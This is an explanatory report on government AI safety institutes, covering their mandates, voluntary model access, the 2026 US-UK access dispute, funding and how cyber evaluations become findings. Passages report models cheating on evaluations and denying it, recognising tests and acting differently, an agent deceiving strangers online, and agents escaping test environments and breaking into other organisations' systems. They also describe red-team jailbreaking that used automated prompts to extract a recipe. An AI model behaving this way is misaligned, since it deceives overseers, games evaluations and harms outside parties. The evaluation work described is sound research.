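# How AI safety institutes turn frontier safety research into decisions by governments, companies and civil society

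## What AI safety institutes are and what they are asked to do

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests the most advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate the companies that build them. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia have since followed. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

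Governments wanted these bodies because private companies were building the most advanced AI systems and also doing most of the testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that only a few private organisations were evaluating such systems, mostly inside the AI companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secrets that only a state holds. To judge whether a model really helps someone make a chemical weapon, for example, the tester has to know a fair amount about making one. Ministers gave the new institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission is fairly modest, because the institute could fulfil it while leaving every decision to others.

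### Where the institutes came from

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces this type of institute to the UK. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses). The taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and became the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park, the first in a series of international meetings on AI safety. The governments there signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable systems. The declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries and also covered the possibility that people lose control of a system.

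The US announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three bodies the "first wave" because they all grew out of the Bletchley process and are similar.

Others fit the pattern less closely. The EU AI Office opened in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's AI law, so it had regulatory work from the start. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, Canada set aside money for an institute, and France planned an evaluation centre. This brought the number of jurisdictions with an institute or plans for one to seven by October 2024. India and Australia announced theirs in 2025.

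### What they have in common

On the account by Araujo and colleagues, a first-wave institute is safety-focused, governmental and technical, and it has no regulatory powers.

"Safety-focused" means that the institute studies the most advanced general-purpose models, which change faster than most ministries can follow. Other AI issues, such as its use in hospitals, can be handled by the relevant ministry. Being part of government gives the institute money and access to sensitive information. It also gives the institute some leverage, because a company that refuses a request for access has to consider that the same government could later pass a law. For technical expertise, the UK and US institutes hired well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback.

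Araujo and colleagues think the institutes' lack of regulatory power has mostly helped them, though most people would count it as a weakness. They argue that a body that cannot fine anyone needs less procedure, attracts less political fighting and can stay small and quick. This is, by their own account, an opinion, and they had less than a year of history to base it on. But without regulatory power, UK AISI's work depends on companies agreeing to cooperate. A parliamentary committee stressed this weakness in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

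Araujo and colleagues then sort the institutes' work into three functions:

- **Research** produces knowledge about what advanced models can do and about how to make them safer.
- **Standards** work tries to shape how companies and governments behave, through guidelines and agreed procedures.
- **Cooperation** connects governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, and connects the institutes with each other.

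Evaluation is central to an institute's work on research, standards and international cooperation. Researchers learn about a model by testing it, and a good test can become the standard one. Two governments that run the same test can compare results, which is hard if they define "dangerous" differently.

The scheme is an outsider's simplification, and the institutes have not always described themselves this way. The UK institute's founding paper listed its functions as evaluations, foundational research and information exchange. Standards were not a separate function, although ministers hoped to support "greater standardisation" in how people test models. In 2024 the UK left standard-setting to a separate AI Standards Hub led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The US institute, which was set up within a standards agency, planned to work on standards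 from the start.

### What a test involves

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model loses this status as more capable ones are developed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a frontier model in June 2024, when Anthropic had UK AISI test it before release, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might put a model in a simulated company network, tell it to steal a particular file, and record how far it gets. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called *pre-deployment testing*.

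*Safeguards* are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a chatbot's refusal to provide a nerve agent recipe. They complicate testing because a refusal shows little about whether the model could provide the recipe. For this reason, developers frequently give the US institute, CAISI, models with the safeguards reduced or removed, as it explained in May 2026, when it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Testers can then measure separately what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Both matter because someone may eventually find a way around the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them.

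Testing priorities have differed between countries and over time. The UK's 2023 plan covered misuse (cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation), harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, which includes a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The American list now covers a narrower range of harms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the institute will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and will also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries.

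### From describing to prescribing

Araujo and colleagues see research as connecting the frontier of AI safety to "decision-relevant recommendations across government, industry, and civil society". They call standards a "more prescriptive" function. In other words, institutes use research to inform other people's choices, but begin to tell them what to choose when they work on standards.

The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that UK AISI had measured the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. This finding is clearly relevant to decisions, but it doesn't determine what a minister should do. A minister could respond by paying for better defences in hospitals, proposing a law on model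 releases, or waiting for the next measurement.

At the prescriptive end there are three kinds of document, and they differ in how hard they are to ignore.

A *guideline* is published advice that nobody is obliged to follow. In July 2024 the US institute issued a draft guideline on managing the misuse of powerful models, with suggestions on how to set risk thresholds (levels of risk at which a developer should act) and guard a model against theft.

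A *standard* is an agreed, repeatable specification, normally adopted by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization. For example, A4 is a standard paper size, so A4 sheets from any manufacturer fit any A4 printer. A standard for AI testing might fix how many attempts a model gets at each task and how testers report the score, so that results from London and Tokyo can be compared. Most standards are voluntary, but a contract or a law can make one binding by referring to it.

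*Regulation* is a rule with legal consequences for breaking it. The AI Act requires companies that provide certain powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

In a hypothetical test, an institute has a new model attempt 50 simulated break-ins to a hospital network. The model completes 20 with its safeguards off and 12 with them on.

The institute could just describe what it found by publishing those numbers and how it ran the test. Another team that repeats the test properly should get roughly the same figures, whatever it thinks about AI policy.

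The institute could instead recommend that the developer strengthen the safeguards before release. To do that, it needs the test result and also some view of how likely real attackers are to use the model, how much damage they would do, and what people waiting for a useful product would lose from a delay.

Or a government could set a requirement that no company may release a model that completes more than 5 of the 50 tasks with its safeguards on. Somebody has to explain why the limit is 5 rather than 10, and somebody needs the legal power to punish a company that ignores it. The test result is the same 12 out of 50 in all three cases. More testing would not show where the limit belongs, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for the model's benefits.

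Describing and prescribing are harder to separate in practice than in this example. Choosing to test hospital break-ins already reflects a judgement about what matters. Araujo and colleagues have some trouble with the distinction too. They discuss the American draft on misuse under research, where they describe it as "bordering policy recommendations", and then list it again under standards. They also value evaluations partly because passing or failing one should lead to "predefined actions", and a test with an action already attached is fairly close to being a rule. British ministers were wary of this in 2023, writing that UK AISI would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

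Still, the distinction is worth keeping because each step needs a different kind of authority. Technical skill is enough for an institute to earn trust in its measurements, but it may not be enough to earn the right to set limits for everybody else.

Governments do not always separate testing from setting standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by La Nación, makes a comparison with car safety. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI safety institutes mostly just test AI systems, or test them and publish some of the results, and the US institute has recently stopped publishing.

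### The institutes in late 2026

Araujo and colleagues called their account a "simplified snapshot", and parts of it are now out of date. They guessed that France might start a second wave of institutes with more interest in innovation, and the US institute has since moved a long way in that direction. Its current mandate, as NIST sets it out, includes defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so "safety-focused" no longer describes it well. Their point that the institutes lack regulatory powers still applies to the US institute, which works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards.

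The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) remains closer to the 2024 picture. It describes itself as a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff that tests models before and after release and informs policymakers. Its place in government is a little unclear. Its website names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent, but the AI minister's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), appeared under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that ministers have reorganised the departments.

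France, Canada and China have also changed their arrangements since 2024. France now has a national institute for AI evaluation and security, and Canada has formally launched an institute. In China, Araujo and colleagues found only a loose network with weak links to the state, but a newer association now serves as the counterpart to the foreign institutes. Entries in the table dated 2024 or 2025 may be out of date.

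| Jurisdiction | Name | Parent body | Main work | Legal powers over AI companies | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, by its own website | Testing frontier models, safety research, advice to government | None | November 2026, AI Security Institute |
| US | CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Testing for national security risks, assessing foreign systems, guidelines and voluntary standards | None | November 2026, NIST |
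| EU | EU AI Office | European Commission | Codes of practice, evaluation of general-purpose models | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | October 2024, Araujo and colleagues |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Surveys, study of evaluation methods, guidelines | None | October 2024, Araujo and colleagues |
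| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, designated as the AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority made the designation | Research | None known | October 2024, Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Safety research | None | Launch, November 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinating evaluation and security research in existing public bodies | None | Launch, early 2025 |
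| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing, monitoring, advice to government | None | Announcement, November 2025 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through a network of universities and other partners | None | Announcement, January 2025 |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | No single ministry; a network of research institutions | Research exchange and representation abroad | None | Launch, February 2025 |

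## What the institutes depend on: model access, money and a political mandate

Most of the bodies in that table have no legal power over AI companies. The EU AI Office can legally demand access to a model, but the others can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. They also need money, staff who could earn much more in industry, and a government that still wants the work done. An institute can lose any of these. In 2026 the UK institute missed the pre-release testing of an important American model, and the US institute lost a director after three months.

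### How a voluntary access agreement works

In May 2026 the US institute, then still called CAISI, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesperson said its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were ongoing under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI said the older agreements now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms of access therefore changed with the government's priorities, without a new law.

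CAISI announced only an outline of the terms, but that outline and what British officials and staff have disclosed about their own practice give a fair idea of how an agreement works.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. This should spare companies from negotiating with several agencies.

The developer then gives the testers a model that the public can't use yet, often with weakened safeguards. Some of the models in CAISI's 40-plus evaluations were still unreleased in May.

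UK AISI's researchers get no information about how companies train and build the top models, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. If a model refuses to help build a bomb, the researchers can see the refusal and try to get around it, but they can't check what the developer did in training to produce it, or whether the model had already seen questions like theirs.

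In a test described in the same report, four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

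The American agreements let experts from other parts of government join the testing. These experts regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where a weapons specialist can, in principle, compare a model's answer with secret information without showing that information to the company.

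Test results go to parts of the government and to the developer, which tries to fix any problems and tells the testers what it did. The public may see none of them. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models the institute tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. The New York Times found that the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

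Timing also affects what testers can do. Testers who get a model a month before launch can report a weakness, wait for the developer to fix it, and test the fix, while those who get it two days before may only have time to report the weakness. The American agreements also cover testing after release, which helps, but by then customers are using the model.

Much of this does not apply to open models, because an institute can test them without permission once their developers publish them for anyone to download. Institutes depend most on developers' goodwill for closed models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 the Trump administration met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review that would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

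### The dispute over British access in autumn 2026

UK AISI began the year with unusually good access to models. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model's hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the US to receive it for safety testing. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

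By the time the minister spoke, the Trump administration had blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Downing Street was lobbying for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

News reports give different reasons for the block. The Financial Times reported that officials had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* summarises that reporting in Russian. Financial Express, relying on the news agency UPI, instead linked the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon.

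In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. One of the two offices behind the request was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

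The autumn dispute began on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some officials in London suspected that Anthropic was acting at Washington's request but had no confirmation.

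Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed part of this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, but that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his broader argument that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". An institute can follow the frontier fairly well without seeing every model, but only if at least one frontier developer keeps cooperating.

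On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

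Politico described this as a request to wait, though some later coverage called it a ban. A request to wait would also fit with the testing of Astra, if American testers had seen that model first.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. In public, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had released several more models on 22 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* took the report to mean that UK AISI had missed those too, though neither company confirmed it.

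The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by AI minister Kanishka Narayan and said the restored access covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

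The next day, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. Ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, and Narayan did not either, but he said a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In these accounts, named officials have confirmed only that nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1 when it came out and that UK AISI was testing new models by 12 October. The report of the White House request relies on unnamed officials, but it is still quite well supported because they came from both governments and spoke to different news organisations. The report of the reversal relies mainly on the Telegraph. Narayan's statement is consistent with it, but Narayan named only a Google model, while the reported request concerned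 OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement does not establish that Mythos 5.1 ever reached London.

The length of the gap is also uncertain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts it at 17 days, exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but none of these accounts gives the date of the request. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal.

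Even a short delay in access to a model can matter. Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced work in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where governments most want warning. Testers who get such a model after six weeks can still measure what it does, but the British government goes without that information in the meantime, and any fix is delayed too.

### Money and staff

The funding figures that journalists usually compare are not equivalent. The New York Times compared £360 million of British government money, about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would receive in 2026. The British figure is a total with no stated period, so the 48-fold difference cannot be read as a ratio of annual spending.

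The UK institute is much better funded than the American one, but the size of the gap depends on how many years we assume its £360 million covers. If the money covered the three years since 2023, it would be £120 million a year, or about $160 million, which is 16 times the American budget. If it had to last six years, it would be about $80 million a year, or eight times the American budget.

Both figures leave out help from elsewhere in government. CAISI can use experts from other agencies, and UK AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which have their own budgets.

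UK AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. At that salary, the American institute's whole $10 million budget would pay for about 50 people and leave nothing for computing or offices. A body of that size has to choose between testing more models and studying a few of them well. The British institute has also been able to do slower research, for example on whether models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If they do, many other test results become harder to trust, so this research is useful even though it doesn't produce a verdict on any particular model.

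A salary of £145,000 is high by government standards, but AI companies pay far more. Many of the institute's roughly 100 employees turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". They came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

Institutes need to hire quickly because models go out of date within a year. Flexible hiring rules have helped UK AISI do this. The British civil service normally has to recruit through open competition, which is slow, but its recruitment regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government and point to the commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment.

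People hired from AI companies know how the models work and where a developer might have cut corners, but they may also have friends, shares or future jobs there. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, although he could have kept it and become much richer. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

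Selling shares removes the financial stake someone already has in a company, but not the conflict of interest created by a job they might want there in three years. That conflict matters because a "tour of duty" is temporary.

Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and at first intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government agency that funds high-risk research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA. In a letter about the resignation, Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies. Neither letter contains an accusation against anyone at UK AISI, but the institute recruits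 from the same small group of people and loses staff to it.

People who leave the institute may still criticize AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the companies lacked the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026, and de Zoete was director by September.

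### Who decides what an institute looks for

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that UK AISI would replace "Safety" in its name with "Security". In a letter to Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

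The institute's remit excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with them, through a competition for ways to reduce bias and through work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are fit for use. So the government kept some work on the subject but took it away from the team with early access to frontier models. A project on bias in ordinary commercial systems will not show whether an unreleased chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups of people.

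Ministers played down the change. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 plan, which included bias among the harms to society that it would test for. The institute later wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

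Still, the new remit was broader than the name suggests. Kyle's letter kept in scope the possibility that models could become dangerous without anyone misusing them. The institute also continued its work on manipulation, and later in 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots could change people's political opinions.

American priorities have moved further, and the US institute's leaders have changed more often. It also lost the word "safety" from its name when it became CAISI in 2025. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, became director in April 2026 and led CAISI when it announced the May agreements. He resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason, according to Financial Express. Arvind Raman, an engineer who ran the Commerce office above the institute, became acting director.

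In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as the Hindustan Times recounted in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By 30 September NIST had retitled its AI web page, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence*. The institute's name changed again to match, becoming CAISSI. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, so the new name could easily mislead readers about what the staff are testing.

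Control of the institute may be changing along with its name. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also quoted a Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the institute. Fall arrived at about that time, but these accounts do not connect the arrangement with his departure. The White House and the Commerce Department could not immediately be reached for comment. An Associated Press story carried by La Nación also described the institute's staff as reporting to the White House.

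A White House official told The Information that the move was made because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This could well make the testing more useful, because findings could reach the right people sooner without going through a department first.

But Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and asked both companies to withhold models from the British. If he also helps to manage the testers, he has an interest in their results, because a finding that a model is too dangerous to share would support his office's existing policy. Nobody has shown that this interest has affected a test, but it is a reason to publish the test methods so that outsiders can check them.

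### Does dependence on goodwill bias the findings?

When access is voluntary, an institute that wants to test a company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, even if the company makes no threats. A tester could choose a milder word, publish after the launch instead of before it, or study a different question, and may not notice the leniency.

Several kinds of evidence would support the claim. Independent researchers might test the same model and find serious problems that an institute had left out or played down. An institute might become less critical of a company after losing access to its models. Somebody might leak a draft showing the developer's changes. Or companies that gave more access might get more favorable reports than equally risky companies that gave less.

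The public record contains none of this, and there is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim. UK AISI has found and publicly reported major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its red team broke OpenAI's safeguards in hours, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a few months later.

The best-known example is weaker evidence of independence than it seems. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* recounts that UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and warned that it could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But Anthropic had already declared Mythos too dangerous to release, so the institute was agreeing with the company. A report that a model is very good at hacking can also serve as publicity for it. Findings about broken safeguards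 are better evidence of independence, because no company wants to hear that its safety measures failed.

The reported White House policy explains UK AISI's exclusion from the testing of Mythos 5.1 better than retaliation by Anthropic does, because every other organisation outside the US also lacked the model. The order of events in 2026 could suggest retaliation, since Anthropic left the institute out after it published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. But Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, so the post gave it little reason to retaliate.

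The subtler version of the claim is much harder to test. Suppose an institute tests ten models and publishes reports on six. It might have withheld the other four reports because they were dull, because there were good reasons for secrecy, or because they embarrassed a company that asked for silence. Outsiders can't tell which, and in Britain they don't know how many models were tested, because ministers will not list them. The American institute has completed dozens of evaluations but recently stopped publishing, so outsiders have even less evidence about its work.

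Parliament could do some of the checking, since MPs can question the institute directly. But Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete in September that his committee had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months, and then got a date when members would be away. This may just be bad scheduling, but it is a poor sign in a body whose unpublished work outsiders have to take on trust.

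A state-backed institute depends less on companies' goodwill than it appears to. If OpenAI refused to give a model to a private evaluator such as Apollo Research, the evaluator could do little more than complain. A company that refuses a government also has to consider the government's power over its business. In 2026, for example, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic at very short notice and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC's sources, that the government also took over approving which organisations get early access to both companies' models, though the White House calls participation voluntary.

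In June Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing system. But OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, and in the meantime cooperation didn't "seem all that voluntary", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

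The reply works well for the US institute but much less well for the British one. Britain's only major AI developer, Google DeepMind, is American-owned. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. When access failed that autumn, the reported solution was for a British minister to lobby Washington. The institute depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies, and the US government's leverage had worked against it.

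State backing also exposes the institutes to the government's other interests. On the day Kyle renamed the British institute, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A different unit negotiated the partnership, and the deal doesn't show that anyone softened a test. But the government now hoped for growth from a company whose models it was supposed to examine critically. In the US, the institute assesses foreign AI systems while its mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. An outsider could check for bias by comparing how it tests American and Chinese models, but only if it publishes both sets of results in the same detail.

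## How a test result becomes a finding

An institute with access to a model still has to turn a broad worry, such as "AI could help criminals break into companies", into something it can measure, and the measurement into a sentence that a minister can use. The institute chooses a harm, describes how it would come about, sets tasks that stand in for it, draws out the model's full ability, scores the attempts, compares the score with a reference point, and states the result in plain words. Each step involves a judgement, and good statistics can't make up for a bad judgement in the early steps.

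UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", is a useful case because the institute has said fairly clearly what it did and didn't measure. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### From a worry to a test

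The harm in this case is a cyberattack on an organisation. Choosing which harm to test for is mostly a political judgement, and the danger is that nobody looks for the others. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI learned by accident, while measuring hacking skill, that an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools) would try to deceive strangers on the internet to finish a task.

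The next step is to set out the *threat model*, a description of who would cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. For The Last Ones, UK AISI assumed an attacker who already has access to a small company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to an AI agent. An institute could just as reasonably worry about an unskilled criminal who asks a chatbot for advice. It would then have to compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't, and it might get a different answer. If getting into the network is the hard part for real attackers, a test that starts inside the network will make the danger look greater than it is.

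Institutes test models on tasks that stand in for real harm, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital. UK AISI has a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many of them require the model to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called a "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

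Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real attack requires many in sequence, so the institute also built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview could not finish another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed very little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

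*Elicitation* means trying to bring out a model's full ability. Testers might switch off its safeguards, give it better tools or let it work for longer. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The score of 3 out of 10 therefore depends partly on how many tokens the institute was willing to pay for. A foreign intelligence agency could easily pay for more, though a criminal gang might pay for fewer.

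A success is much better evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task sets a lower bound on what a model can do. The testers may not have tried hard enough when a model fails, so a failure doesn't set an upper bound in the same way.

### From a score to a sentence

UK AISI scores The Last Ones by whether the model takes over the network and by how many of the 32 steps it completes, which gives credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But a model that stops at step 22 hasn't taken over the network, and the steps may not be equally hard.

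The bigger problem is cheating, which UK AISI defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to get the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the testing software. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for this sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

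Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't help much, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI instead uses a second AI model to search the record of each run for cheating, and its staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but it cannot rule this out because it has no way to count the cases it missed.

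A score also needs a comparison. Comparing a model with earlier models works well if they all get the same tasks and token budget. UK AISI gave both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 ten runs at up to 100 million tokens, but several older models got only five runs at that budget, so their averages are less reliable. Officials will probably find a comparison with human experts easier to understand, but it is less certain because experts work at different speeds and the 20-hour figure is an estimate.

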